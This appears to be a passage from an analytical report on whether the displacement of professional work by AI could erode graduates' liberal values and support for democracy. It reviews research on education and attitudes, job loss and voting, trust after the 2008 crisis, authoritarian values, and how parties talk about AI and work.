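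In Scott's study, a degree reduced authoritarianism by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 38th percentile. It reduced racial prejudice by about half as much. Graduates' values then changed little for the rest of the study, which Scott thinks fits learning at university better than a gradual response to adult life.

But Scott's estimate includes everything that followed from the degree, including a better job. By the first adult interview, at 26, many graduates had been working for several years. If economic security sustains liberal values, people with steady careers from 26 to 42 would also have had steady values. The study therefore gives good evidence that getting a degree changes people's values, but it cannot separate the effect of the education itself from the effect of the better job.

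Simon, Devine and Furlong (2025), in *What drives the link between university study and attitudinal change*, found a much smaller change in a more recent panel, run by the British Election Study from 2014 to 2024. On a scale from 0 (liberal) to 10 (authoritarian), people who graduated during the panel averaged 5.45 beforehand and 5.27 afterwards. People without degrees went from 7.03 to 6.89. The gap between the two groups was therefore almost as large before graduation (1.58 points) as after it (1.62).

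The comparison may understate the effect of university. The "before" score averages every interview before graduation, including some held while people were studying, though using only interviews at least three years earlier gave similar results. The graduates in the panel were also unusually old, at 39 on average, and those who graduated younger changed more.

The two studies may differ partly because of what happens to graduates after university. UK Data Service's *Studying at university decreases Euroscepticism, but only in the long run* describes a British study in which hostility to the European Union fell only some time after people had studied. An effect that takes years to appear could come not only from graduates' courses but also from their later jobs, friends and neighbourhoods, which could all change if they lost their careers.

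American evidence also suggests that university has a modest effect on students' politics. PsyPost reports that Michael Prinzing and colleagues found that students move left at college, but much less than the public assumes. According to Higher Ed Dive, another study found that from 1944 onwards college made men less likely to be moderates, as some moved left and others right.

### Brothers and sisters

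Comparing siblings is another way to remove the influence of upbringing, since they usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood. *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* (Simon, 2022) used British household surveys from 1994 to 2020 to compare graduates with their siblings who had no degree.

Simon's clearest results concern attitudes to gender roles, which she scored from 1 to 5. Graduates were 0.43 points more egalitarian than non-graduates. After she adjusted for occupation, parents' background, ability and early attitudes, the gap was 0.18 points. When she compared siblings, it was 0.05. On the environment, a gap of 0.37 points became a small difference in the opposite direction. She concludes that most of the link between degrees and liberal attitudes comes from the kind of people who go to university and the positions they later hold.

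The sibling figures are imprecise because they rest on 1,278 people for gender roles and only 268 for the environment. The true gap in gender attitudes between siblings could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.18, so the sibling result does not rule out Simon's estimate from before she compared siblings. She calculated that the 0.05 gap would have been statistically significant in a larger sample, but this assumes the gap would have stayed the same.

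Simon's results conflict with Scott's less than they appear to. Scott measured the total effect of a degree, while Simon held occupation constant, which removes any effect a degree has by leading to a professional job. If economic security made graduates liberal, Scott would find a clear effect and Simon almost none, which is roughly what happened. The difference could also come from family background or from the different attitudes they studied.

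Simon's figures still suggest a limit to how much a career can explain. The gap in gender attitudes fell by a little over half, from 0.43 to 0.19, when she first adjusted for occupation and background together. Occupation can account for only part of that fall, because the adjustment also included factors such as parents' education and income.

### Extra years at school

Reforms that lengthen compulsory schooling avoid the problem that people usually choose how much education they get. Cavaille and Marshall (2018), in *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes*, studied six reforms in Denmark, France, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden that made pupils stay at secondary school for at least another year. People who stayed because of the reforms were less likely, later in life, to oppose immigration or to feel close to far-right parties. *Does Education Affect Attitudes Towards Immigration*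 (2018) found that a similar reform in West Germany lowered the chance of being very concerned about immigration by about six percentage points for each extra year of schooling. However, Scott cites a Norwegian study that found no significant effect.

These reforms show that education can change attitudes for decades, even in people who did not choose to stay in school. They are weaker evidence about professionals, because a future lawyer would have stayed in school anyway. Extra schooling also tends to raise earnings, so economic security may again be part of the explanation. Scott reports that Cavaille and Marshall do not think the economic benefits account for the whole effect.

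### What graduates studied

Graduates' politics vary by subject, and the professions most exposed to AI do not recruit the most liberal graduates. Hooghe, Marks and Kamphorst (2023), in *Field of Education and the Transnational Cleavage*, scored subjects by how far they teach cultural, communicative, economic and technical skills. Literature and teaching score high on cultural and communicative skills, and accounting, law and engineering on economic and technical skills. Across 13 European countries, a person's subject predicted voting for green and radical-right parties more strongly than their level of education did. People trained in cultural and communicative subjects leaned towards the greens, and those trained in economic and technical subjects leaned towards the radical right. The pattern held for men and women separately, and for people with and without higher education.

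Most of this difference comes from who chooses each subject. In Dutch and German panels, Hooghe and colleagues found that the strongest links formed before students specialised, although studying and working in a field added something. In the British panel, too, future humanities and social science students averaged 4.9 on the authoritarian scale before they graduated, while students of other subjects averaged 6.0. The second group then moved slightly further in a liberal direction than the first, which does not fit the claim that humanities lecturers convert their students to liberal views.

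Hooghe and colleagues also found that people voted differently depending on what others in their occupation had studied, regardless of their own field of study. If part of that is influence at work, a displaced analyst who found a job in a school might come to vote differently from one who joined a building firm. But people also choose occupations that suit them, and a displaced worker may have little choice.

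It is therefore risky to assume that displaced software engineers and accountants will behave like the average graduate. They start closer to the radical right than teachers do, and they may have fewer liberal convictions that losing a career could weaken.

### What changes when people lose work

Graduates' economic opinions seem less settled than their social ones. In Scott's study, a degree moved people to the right on economic questions by 0.15 to 0.35 standard deviations, depending on how he handled missing answers. This shift may depend on earnings. Graduates in the study seemed slightly to the left of other people at 26 and to their right at 30, which Scott thinks could be because a degree takes time to raise earnings, or just because the questions changed. Other researchers he cites disagree about how much of the rightward shift remains after accounting for income and occupation.

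If pay moves graduates to the right, losing it should move them back. In *Explaining Social Policy Preferences*, Margalit (2013) interviewed the same national sample of Americans over four years, before and after the 2008 financial crisis. People who lost their jobs became more supportive of welfare spending, and the views of the left-leaning and right-leaning people among them moved closer together. Margalit reports that their opinions returned to roughly where they had been soon after they found new work.

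Margalit's result may understate how long professionals who lose their jobs would go on wanting more welfare spending. A redundant solicitor who becomes an office administrator has work again, but not her former income or status. The new job would end her desire for more welfare spending if it came from having no wage, but might not if she had stopped trusting the labour market to reward her training.

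Upward and Wright (2023), in *Income shocks, political support and voting behaviour*, followed more than 5,000 British workers for up to ten years after they lost their jobs. They compared them with similar workers who had not, weighting the comparison group so that the two groups had the same earlier pay, education and politics. Ten years on, the job losers still earned about 20% less than the workers who had kept their jobs. The political effects were small:

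| Outcome | Change after losing a job |
|---|---|
| Support for the governing party | 2 to 3 points lower for up to ten years |
| Support for no party at all | About 2 points higher after one to three years, then no clear difference |
| Support for left-wing parties | About 1 point lower after one to three years, then no clear difference |
| Support for smaller parties in England | No clear difference |
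| Opposition to the European Union | No clear difference |

The study in the last row comes closest to testing whether job loss makes people less liberal. Workers who lost their jobs were more hostile to the EU than other workers, but they already had been before the job loss. A researcher who had interviewed them only once would probably have attributed this hostility to the job loss. Upward and Wright also found no political effect on people whose partners had lost a job, even though their household income had fallen.

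Upward and Wright group all English parties except the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats together as smaller parties, so their measure would miss a voter's move from the Greens to the UK Independence Party. They review a German study by Braakmann, which used company closures and also found that people who lost their jobs abandoned the mainstream parties without moving to the fringe, but they criticise his comparison group.

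The main results in the American and British panels combine graduates with everyone else, and British job losers had less education than other workers. Graduates might react less strongly to job loss because they usually have savings and find work sooner, or more strongly because they have more income and status to lose. Neither panel covers a period when a whole profession was shrinking, so both show how individuals react to losing jobs that still exist elsewhere.

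### Who employs the middle class

Support for democracy is distinct from attitudes to immigration, welfare and the death penalty. The political scientist Bryn Rosenfeld argues in *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2020) that whether middle-class people support democracy depends on who pays them. Using surveys from post-Soviet countries, she found that professionals who worked for the state were less likely to favour democracy than those in private firms. State-sector professionals were also less likely than their private-sector counterparts to join the Russian protests against electoral fraud in 2011 and 2012.

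In her account, an autocrat who employs doctors, engineers and managers gives them a reason to fear political change, because a new government might not protect their jobs. Education does not explain the difference, since both groups are educated. However, people who are already comfortable with the regime may be more willing to work for it, which could explain part of the difference.

Jie Chen's *A Middle Class Without Democracy* (2013) reports a similar pattern in Chinese cities, where middle-class people who worked for the state were less supportive of democracy than those who did not. Both cases are autocracies, where state employees have an interest in supporting an authoritarian government. In a democracy such as Sweden, the same self-interest would give them a reason to support democratic government.

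State employees do not always support the regime that employs them. In Weimar Germany, many teachers and officials turned against the democracy they worked for. Rosenfeld's work is therefore a warning about how professionals displaced by AI earn their living afterwards. If they moved from private firms into jobs or payments that a ruling party could withdraw from its critics, they would have a reason to keep quiet when it broke the rules. A former banker with a protected civil service post would be much freer to object than one whose contract came up for renewal every year.

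## Does job insecurity weaken support for democracy itself?

Job insecurity makes people more likely to vote against the government and less satisfied with how democracy works. There is much less evidence that it makes them reject elections, independent courts or minority rights, although people in British and American regions that faced strong competition from Chinese imports hold somewhat more authoritarian values than people elsewhere. No study has tested whether professionals who lose work to AI become less committed to democratic rules, so any claim about them relies on evidence from other groups and other economic shocks.

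### Voting against the government

Insecure workers can protest democratically by voting against whoever is in office. Van Overbeke (2024), in *It's the robots, stupid?*, studied 20 European countries between 2012 and 2018 and found that workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to reject the governing parties. The link was weaker among at-risk workers with permanent contracts, more education or co-determination rights, which give employees a say in running their company. In an earlier doctoral thesis, Van Overbeke (2022) also found less voting against governments where firms introduced machines through negotiation, which spread the burden more fairly.

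Graduates may have stayed loyal because they expected to find other good work, in which case education would protect less once AI reduced openings in several professions at once. They may instead have stayed loyal because education had given them more confidence in the political system, and that protection might last. The pattern in *It's the robots, stupid?* fits both explanations. The data also predate language models, so few lawyers or engineers would have counted as at risk.

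Automation risk may also be a proxy for how much skill a job requires. Westerman and colleagues found that the links between automation risk and political preferences generally disappeared once they accounted for skill requirements. They did not examine votes against governments, but the same problem could arise there, since people in less skilled jobs may dislike governments for reasons unrelated to automation.

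Voting out a government usually does democracy no harm, but it did in Hungary. In 2010, after a severe economic crisis and years of scandal under the Socialists, voters gave the opposition party Fidesz a two-thirds majority in parliament. The new government then rewrote the constitution and reduced the powers of the constitutional court. Many Fidesz voters had probably wanted to remove a failed government, not to weaken the limits on its successor. Discontented professionals could contribute to the same result without changing their opinion of democratic rules.

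### Trust after the 2008 crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment rose above 20% in Greece and Spain, while in Germany it soon fell back to its earlier level. *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017) uses these differences to study how unemployment affects trust. It combines regional unemployment rates with the European Social Survey for 184 regions in 24 countries from 2000 to 2014. The study follows each region over time and compares it only with others in the same part of Europe.

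The researchers used construction's share of the regional economy as an instrument. Construction boomed before 2008 and collapsed afterwards, so regions that depended on it lost more jobs for reasons that had little to do with local opinion. Construction could also affect politics through bribery, but reported corruption was no higher in regions with more construction.

The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, when a region's unemployment rate rises by five points. "No clear change" means chance could explain the difference.

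| Attitude | Direct comparison of regions | With construction as the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with democracy | −2.7 | −6.0 |
| Trust in the national parliament | −1.5 | −3.7 |
| Trust in politicians | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Trust in the European Parliament | No clear change | −4.1 |
| Trust in the legal system | No clear change | No clear change |
| Trust in the police | No clear change | No clear change |
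| Trust in other people | No clear change | No clear change |

People mainly lost confidence in politicians and in how well the system was working. Trust in the police did not fall under any method. The evidence on courts is less consistent, because trust in the legal system fell in some of Algan and colleagues' other comparisons. Even the clear effects are moderate. A fall of 1.5 points in trust in parliament is about a seventh of a standard deviation.

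Algan and colleagues caution that people in regions with high unemployment do not necessarily hold undemocratic beliefs. They were also less satisfied with the government, the economy and their own lives, which suggests general unhappiness with results. In Easton's terms, most of the support lost was probably specific. But Algan and colleagues also think that discontent with the economy had spread to democracy itself, because people felt that institutions had failed to protect them. In the German panel that Menzner and Schweizer studied, falling satisfaction often preceded changes in deeper attitudes, so a long period of dissatisfaction could matter more than the size of these effects suggests.

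The link between unemployment and distrust was weaker among college graduates. The results are also a poor guide to professionals because the instrument captures the effects of unemployment in places that lost construction jobs, and few construction workers had degrees. Older people lost more trust than younger people, although the young suffered more of the unemployment, so many of the disillusioned must have been reacting to other people's losses.

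Algan and colleagues found that votes depended on how much unemployment had risen rather than on how high it was. Each one-point rise in unemployment was associated with a rise of 2 to 4 points in the vote share of anti-establishment parties, a category that includes the radical left, the far right, populists and opponents of the EU. When they compared averages from before and after the crisis, the radical left had gained and the far right had not. Turnout did not change. Professionals usually have low unemployment, so they could face a large increase and still be better off than most workers. If people respond mainly to losing ground, professionals might react strongly anyway.

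AI has probably had little effect on satisfaction with democracy so far. Even if it caused every missing job in the US payroll records, about 1% of employment, and unemployment rose by one point as a result, satisfaction would fall by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. An ordinary opinion poll could not detect a change that small.

The economist Francesco Giavazzi (2017), commenting on *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, called the link with unemployment good news because Europe's economy was recovering. But German unemployment had returned to its earlier level years before the radical-right Alternative for Germany did well in the 2017 election. A recovery would also do less for people whose occupation had shrunk permanently.

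Industrial robots, which replaced workers gradually, seem to have had a similar effect on satisfaction. Dolan reports that Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with the government and with democracy. Those exposed, according to Stanig, included young people who could not find the kind of stable factory job that earlier generations could get. Today's graduates who cannot find a first professional job are in a similar position, except that they spent years at university preparing for it.

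### Does expecting AI to take jobs reduce trust?

Most people have not lost a job to AI, but expecting it to replace workers may affect how they see democracy. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, tested this with two experiments and a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. The survey took place in April and May 2021 (Tognetti, 2026, *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*), more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

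ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* reports that respondents averaged 3.16 on a five-point scale when asked whether AI destroys more jobs than it creates, so opinion leaned only slightly towards job losses. Belief in net job losses was especially widespread in economically developed countries, according to the University of Vienna, where two of the researchers work. People who held this belief were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, for example in discussing technology policy. Both links remained after the researchers adjusted for political views, attitudes to technology and social background.

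As in Knotz's survey, the belief may have followed from the political attitude instead of causing it. The sample is also so large (37,079 people) that even a politically negligible correlation of about 0.01 would pass the usual test for statistical significance.

The experiments address whether the expectation of job losses or the distrust of democracy came first. The researchers recruited 1,202 people to represent the British population and randomly gave each a description of a future in which AI either eliminated more jobs than it created or created more than it eliminated. People who read about job losses reported greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part politically in decisions about AI. A second experiment, with 1,200 Americans, produced the same pattern, as had a smaller one with 400 Americans in an earlier version of the paper. The researchers registered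 their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), an announcement by the Munich university where Granulo works, describes the loss of trust as significant. That means chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the effect is large. The sample size does imply a rough minimum. If about 600 people read each text, the difference between the groups must be at least this large to pass the usual test:

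1.96 × √(2 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.11 standard deviations

That is about 0.17 points on a 1-to-7 scale with a standard deviation of 1.5. The true effect could be much larger, but an effect this size is enough to pass the test.

Because participants read one of two opposing texts, the gap between the two groups may come as much from the hopeful text as from the gloomy one. To use invented numbers, if trust in democracy averaged 4.0 among people who read neither text, 3.9 among readers of the job-loss text, and 4.3 among readers of the job-creation text, the gap would be 0.4 points, but the job-loss text would account for only a quarter of it. Including a third group that read a neutral text would have separated the two effects.

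The phrase "erosion of trust" could also mean either that participants trusted democracy less after reading or that they predicted trust would fall in the future they had just imagined. The second would be weak evidence about their own attitudes. Effects from a single text also often fade within weeks. News about AI and jobs continues for years, so repetition could make its effect last longer, but most people also hear hopeful stories that may offset the gloomy ones.

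Another experiment suggests that such texts do little to change what people expect for themselves. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which three groups read that AI would be able to replace workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The texts named software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses among the people at risk. Readers told that the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called beliefs about automation "stubborn". The British and American researchers measured something different, so their results are compatible with this one. People may think worse of a political system that would let AI take many jobs while still expecting to keep their own. Haslberger and colleagues similarly found that using ChatGPT moved people to the left without making them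 more afraid for their jobs.

According to the University of Vienna, the study did not examine the psychological mechanism. The researchers suggest that public communication could reduce the loss of trust by stressing that democratic choices will shape how AI affects work. That could help people who are worried about the future, but it would probably be less convincing to those who have already been replaced.

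People who expect AI to replace workers may still want the state to intervene. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought AI would mainly replace workers and do broad economic harm, while 33.5% thought it would mainly make workers' skills more valuable. The first group favoured taxing and regulating AI and restricting immigration. Some of them may want government protection but doubt that political participation would help them get it, which would explain why readers of the job-loss text were less willing to participate.

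Many people now expect job losses from AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries. In the United States, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Answers depend on how a survey frames the subject, and *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall impact. If expecting job losses reduces satisfaction with democracy, satisfaction should have fallen most in countries where that expectation has spread fastest since 2021. Comparing countries in this way would be a better test than giving people another short text to read, because it would involve beliefs people had held for years.

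### Authoritarian values

Dissatisfied people may still hold liberal values, so researchers have also asked whether economic loss makes people more authoritarian, meaning more attached to order and conformity and readier to punish those who break social norms. *The Economic Origins of Authoritarian Values* (Ballard-Rosa, Malik and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people across Britain and found more authoritarian values in regions where Chinese imports had done more damage to local employment. The difference came mainly from the wish to see norm-breakers punished, called *authoritarian aggression*. The researchers attribute this to frustration, since a large economic shock prevents people from reaching goals they had expected to reach.

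*Economic Decline, Social Identity, and Authoritarian Values in the United States* (Ballard-Rosa, Jensen and Scheve, 2022) found a similar link, but mainly in ethnically diverse regions. It attributed the link to a threat to group status, as in Mutz's account of the 2016 election, but traced that threat to the economic decline of a historically dominant group.

Frustration could affect professionals too, since it depends on blocked expectations rather than poverty. A trainee lawyer who has spent seven years preparing for work that no longer exists has higher expectations to be disappointed than most people. But both studies compare regions, so the people who became more authoritarian may not be the ones who lost work. They also measured values only after the imports had arrived, so the regions may already have differed.

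*Polarizing Automation*, a student thesis that uses survey data from 19 European countries, links exposure to automation to authoritarian attitudes and to demand for a larger state role in the economy. It deserves less weight than the import studies, partly because differences in schooling could explain the link to authoritarian attitudes.

Rising unemployment after 2008 had a narrower effect. Algan and colleagues found that people in regions where unemployment rose became less willing to admit immigrants and more likely to think that immigrants harmed the economy. Their views on whether immigrants enriched cultural life hardly changed. A general turn towards conformity should have changed their views on culture too. The import shocks had lasted longer, which may be why they seem to have changed deeper values.

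Holding authoritarian values is not the same as rejecting democracy. A person can want long prison sentences and strict schools and still insist that the government obey the courts. Whether insecurity would make professionals more authoritarian depends partly on where their liberal values came from, and no study has tracked those values as a profession declined.

### Would voters punish a candidate who broke the rules?

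Most citizens of established democracies tell pollsters that they support democracy, so these answers are a weak guide to what they would accept from their own side. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) instead asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates who differed in party and policy. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges appointed by the other party, prosecuting critical journalists or closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party.

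Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12% of their votes on average. In contests that resembled real elections, where the candidates came from different parties and had the usual policies, the loss was about 3.5%. Only about 13% of respondents were willing to abandon their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position if that meant voting for the other party. Republicans and Democrats behaved alike, and strong partisans punished their own side least.

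The experiment suggests how job loss could endanger democracy without changing anyone's view of democratic rules. In a hypothetical example, a lawyer scores two candidates by how much she likes their policies, then subtracts 3 points from any candidate who would ignore the courts.

| | Candidate who would ignore the courts | Candidate who would obey them |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI affects her firm | 6 − 3 = 3 | 5 |
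| After the first candidate promises to reserve legal work for humans | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 |

A voter may choose the law-abiding candidate at first and later choose one who would ignore the courts, because she has come to care more about a policy the second candidate supports. She still objects to ignoring the courts as much as before, so her answers to a survey about democratic rules would not change.

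Graham and Svolik studied partisanship and polarisation, so applying their argument to job insecurity goes beyond their findings. Their results also don't show how professionals would differ from other voters. Lawyers might object more than most people to a candidate who ignores court rulings, because their work depends on governments obeying the courts. Engineers and accountants have less reason to object. A 3.5% penalty can still decide a close election, so a small group of professionals who stopped imposing it could matter in a closely divided country.

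### When depressions helped extremists

The years between the world wars should provide the clearest evidence on whether economic loss can lead to the collapse of a democracy. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013), in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, examined 171 elections in 28 countries. As Algan and colleagues summarise the study, the rise of far-right parties was related to both the depth and the duration of the economic crisis. An economy's cumulative performance over several years mattered, rather than its growth at the time of the election.

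Far-right parties that opposed the democratic system gained most from a depression of a given severity in countries with a short history of democracy, in countries where such parties already existed, and under electoral systems that let small parties into parliament easily. Germany met all these conditions. The United States suffered a fall in output comparable to Germany's, but in 1932 its voters replaced a Republican president with a Democrat, and no extremist party won a substantial share of the vote.

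Long experience of democracy could protect a country because people separate the system from its current leaders. Easton described this as a reservoir of goodwill. But older democracies between the wars also tended to be richer, and several had won the First World War. With only 28 countries to compare, it is hard to be sure that democratic experience itself made the difference.

Later research suggests that the effects of an economic shock may not grow in proportion to its size. Algan and colleagues cite a study by Matakos and Xefteris in which mild recessions helped mainstream parties while deep ones helped anti-establishment parties. They also cite Funke and colleagues, who found that financial crises in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014 led to more polarised politics, more fragmented parliaments and more unrest. Guriev and Papaioannou (2020), in *The Political Economy of Populism*,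 connect research on the 2008 crisis with work on the Great Depression. If the relationship has a threshold, the small effects measured so far cannot show what a much larger loss of professional work would do.

These studies measured the performance of whole economies, so they provide no separate evidence about professionals. A measure based on output would miss a loss of graduate work in an economy that was still growing. The importance of duration is more worrying, because professionals whose tasks had passed permanently to software could remain discontented through several elections, whereas most people who lose their jobs in a depression eventually find similar work after it ends.

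If democratic experience protects countries, even the younger democracies of eastern Europe are better protected than Weimar Germany was. Poland and Romania, for example, have held competitive elections since around 1990.

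## Who would represent displaced professionals, and what power would they have?

Displaced professionals would probably vote more often, have more savings and find it easier to reach politicians than displaced industrial workers did. But in late 2026 few parties were campaigning to protect professional work from AI. The radical left most wanted to restrict AI, but worried graduates have shown no sign of moving towards the radical left, and the radical right mostly wanted faster adoption. Professionals also have influence because employers and governments need their work, and AI could reduce that need.

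### Turnout, money and contacts

Workers whose jobs are easy to automate tend to participate less in politics. *Engaged Robots, and Disengaged Workers* (González-Rostani, 2022) uses surveys from 23 European countries between 2002 and 2018. People more exposed to automation were about 6 percentage points less likely to vote in national elections, 7 points less likely to feel close to a party and 2 points less likely to protest. The differences were smaller among people with higher incomes and where unions were strong. The study compares people in different occupations, who may have differed politically before automation threatened their jobs.

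Better-educated workers in Britain went the other way and became more likely to vote as digital technology raised their pay, while workers with little education became less likely to vote, as Gallego and Kurer found in *From Job Polarization to Political Discontent?*

If fear of AI kept graduates from voting, that could matter more than the votes it moved to other parties. In the calculation based on Knotz's survey, fear moved about four voters in 1,000 to the populist right. If it also cut turnout by 6 points among the 133 worried graduates in that 1,000, about eight people would stop voting. The real number would probably be smaller, since higher incomes seem to protect people from this effect. González-Rostani cites research by Kurer and colleagues in which lasting disadvantage reduced protest but a recent worsening of circumstances increased political activity. Professionals whose careers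 had just begun to decline might therefore become more active before they withdrew from politics.

Most professionals also have more to live on while they look for work or campaign. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, estimated that 37.1 million Americans work in highly exposed jobs. About 70% of them are in jobs whose holders could, on average, manage a change of work, judging by savings, age, skills and local openings. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, lack those advantages, and 86% of this group are women. But savings do not necessarily lead to political action, since an accountant who can afford to retrain may do that and never join a campaign.

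Professionals also have far less money to spend on politics than the AI industry does. Two rival AI groups, Public First and Leading the Future, spent more than $50 million on nearly 50 races in the 2026 American midterm elections (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, gave more than $400 million, making him by far the largest donor.

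Bhaskar Chakravorti, who leads research at Tufts University on which American jobs AI threatens, thinks that connections could make up for this. Most of these workers have not yet organised, but he told Fortune (2026) that with proper organisation they could become a stronger political force than any the country had seen in recent decades. They use LinkedIn, he said, and "know their congressman's phone number".

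### Contracts and licences

Factory workers often had strong unions, but according to Garekar (2026), American unions represent only a small part of the white-collar workforce at risk. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* also reports that some unions have begun to bargain over AI. In May 2026, members of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, won an arbitration case that forced the owner of the news website Politico to shut down two AI tools. The tools had published reports full of errors without editorial review.

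The Politico case shows that a union can force an employer to withdraw AI tools. It is weaker evidence that a union can save jobs, because the complaint concerned unreviewed errors, which better tools might not make. The largest American union federation has asked for more, including guarantees that AI will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts. National Nurses United, which represents more than 225,000 nurses, insists that hospitals get union approval before introducing any technology that affects patient care. Employers can refuse these demands.

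Lawyers and doctors have another protection that steelworkers lacked: most rich countries allow only licensed people to do certain work, such as prescribing many medicines or representing clients in the higher courts. But a licence protects the person who signs a document more than the people who prepare it. If software drafts a law firm's contracts, the partner's licence is as valuable as before, but the firm may need fewer juniors. Programmers, financial analysts and journalists usually don't need a licence.

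Established members also tend to run the bodies that speak for the licensed professions. In Weimar Germany, many such bodies tried to solve a shortage of work by keeping newcomers out. A bar association today might similarly fight hard to stop software from representing clients in court but do little about the loss of trainee posts.

### Where they live

Professionals' votes may count for less than those of displaced factory workers did because of where professionals live. Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* found that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. Those 62 contain 75% of the hundred counties' population, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani*. The exposure measure uses records of how people use Claude and gives tasks that people hand over entirely twice as much weight as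 tasks they do together with AI.

In counties where one party nearly always wins, discontented voters can have more effect in its primaries than in the general election. Lichtenberg thinks this has already happened in New York. In June 2026, candidates backed by the city's democratic socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani, beat several sitting Democratic members of Congress. Manhattan is among the most exposed counties in the country. But the city's high rents could also explain the result, and the Brookings researchers did not claim that exposure changes votes. If Lichtenberg is right, anxious professionals might move a party to the left without changing which party wins.

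Some exposed workers, however, live in competitive states. Arizona and Georgia, both closely contested, are among the 15 most exposed states. Chakravorti's research also points to exposure in the suburbs around large cities, many of them in swing states. A few thousand discontented analysts in the suburbs of Phoenix or Atlanta could affect a presidential election more than many times that number in Manhattan.

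### What parties offer

Politicians in most countries talk about AI at work mainly as something to encourage. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for terms related to AI and automation narrowed these to 19,411. A language model then identified the 5,317 that connected the technology to work, and recorded whether each speaker described it as a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker proposed. The model and a human coder agreed on whether a speech concerned AI and work in about 98% of the speeches they compared.

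Investment and support for adoption made up 55.2% of the proposed responses, regulation and restriction 21.8%, and training 20.6%. Compensation, such as unemployment insurance, basic income or shorter working hours, made up only 2.3%, even though worried graduates in Knotz's survey were more likely than others to want it. Parties differed much more on whether AI was a threat and whether to restrict it.

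| Party family | How its speakers described AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about 90% of speeches, an opportunity in fewer than a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat than an opportunity | Regulation and investment about equally |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Investment and adoption |
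| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | An opportunity in 80% to 86% of speeches, a threat in about a third | Investment and adoption |

The percentages can add up to more than 100 because a speaker could mention both a threat and an opportunity. They exclude speeches with no clear view.

The radical right's position is surprising because many studies link exposure to automation with support for radical-right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these parties find it easier to talk about national strength and falling behind other countries than about workers' rights. If so, the worried graduates in Knotz's survey did not favour the populist right for a promise to protect them from AI. They may have been drawn by its views on immigration or its attacks on the establishment. These parties could still change their position if more voters lost work.

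The radical left offers more protection from AI to professionals who want it, but worried graduates have not shifted toward it. Social democrats, whom many professionals would more naturally support, mostly accept the technology and propose to manage the transition. Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, so a party that promised restrictions might soften them after winning office. However, this comparison cannot show that winning office causes parties to change their position.

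Creative workers have received more attention than other professionals. About 36% of the proposals for regulation concerned copyright, creative work and the media, while 27% concerned protecting workers from displacement and 13% concerned matters such as surveillance and human oversight at work. Copyright gives writers and musicians a legal claim against companies that use their work, and they already had organisations to press such claims before generative AI existed. A financial analyst whose reports were used to train a model rarely has a similar claim, because her employer usually owns them.

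AI's effect on work was still a minor subject, though its share of all speeches rose from about 0.2% in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026. Speeches are also a weaker guide than laws to what governments will do, and parties may change their positions once many people have visibly lost work.

### Do messages about AI mobilise people?

Parties may have said little about AI partly because talking about it does not reliably move people to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, or no statement. They then asked people whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions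 on Change.org, a real petition website.

Among people who read none of the statements, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the change, in percentage points, among people who read each statement.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
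| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The researchers conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduces mobilisation, but only the optimistic and balanced statements had this effect. The pessimistic statement, the closest to what a party defending displaced workers would say, made people want government action without making them less willing to sign or more willing to take part. The drop in willingness came mainly from people who had no clear opinion of AI beforehand, perhaps because a message that stressed uncertainty left them less sure that signing was worthwhile.

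Willingness to sign is also a weak measure of action, since only about 3% of participants signed on the website. Two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 people again and found no lasting effect on their policy preferences. Political statements made the whole sample less divided between the optimistic and pessimistic petitions, but made people in occupations highly exposed to AI more divided. People with the most at stake may therefore respond to a campaign differently from the average voter.

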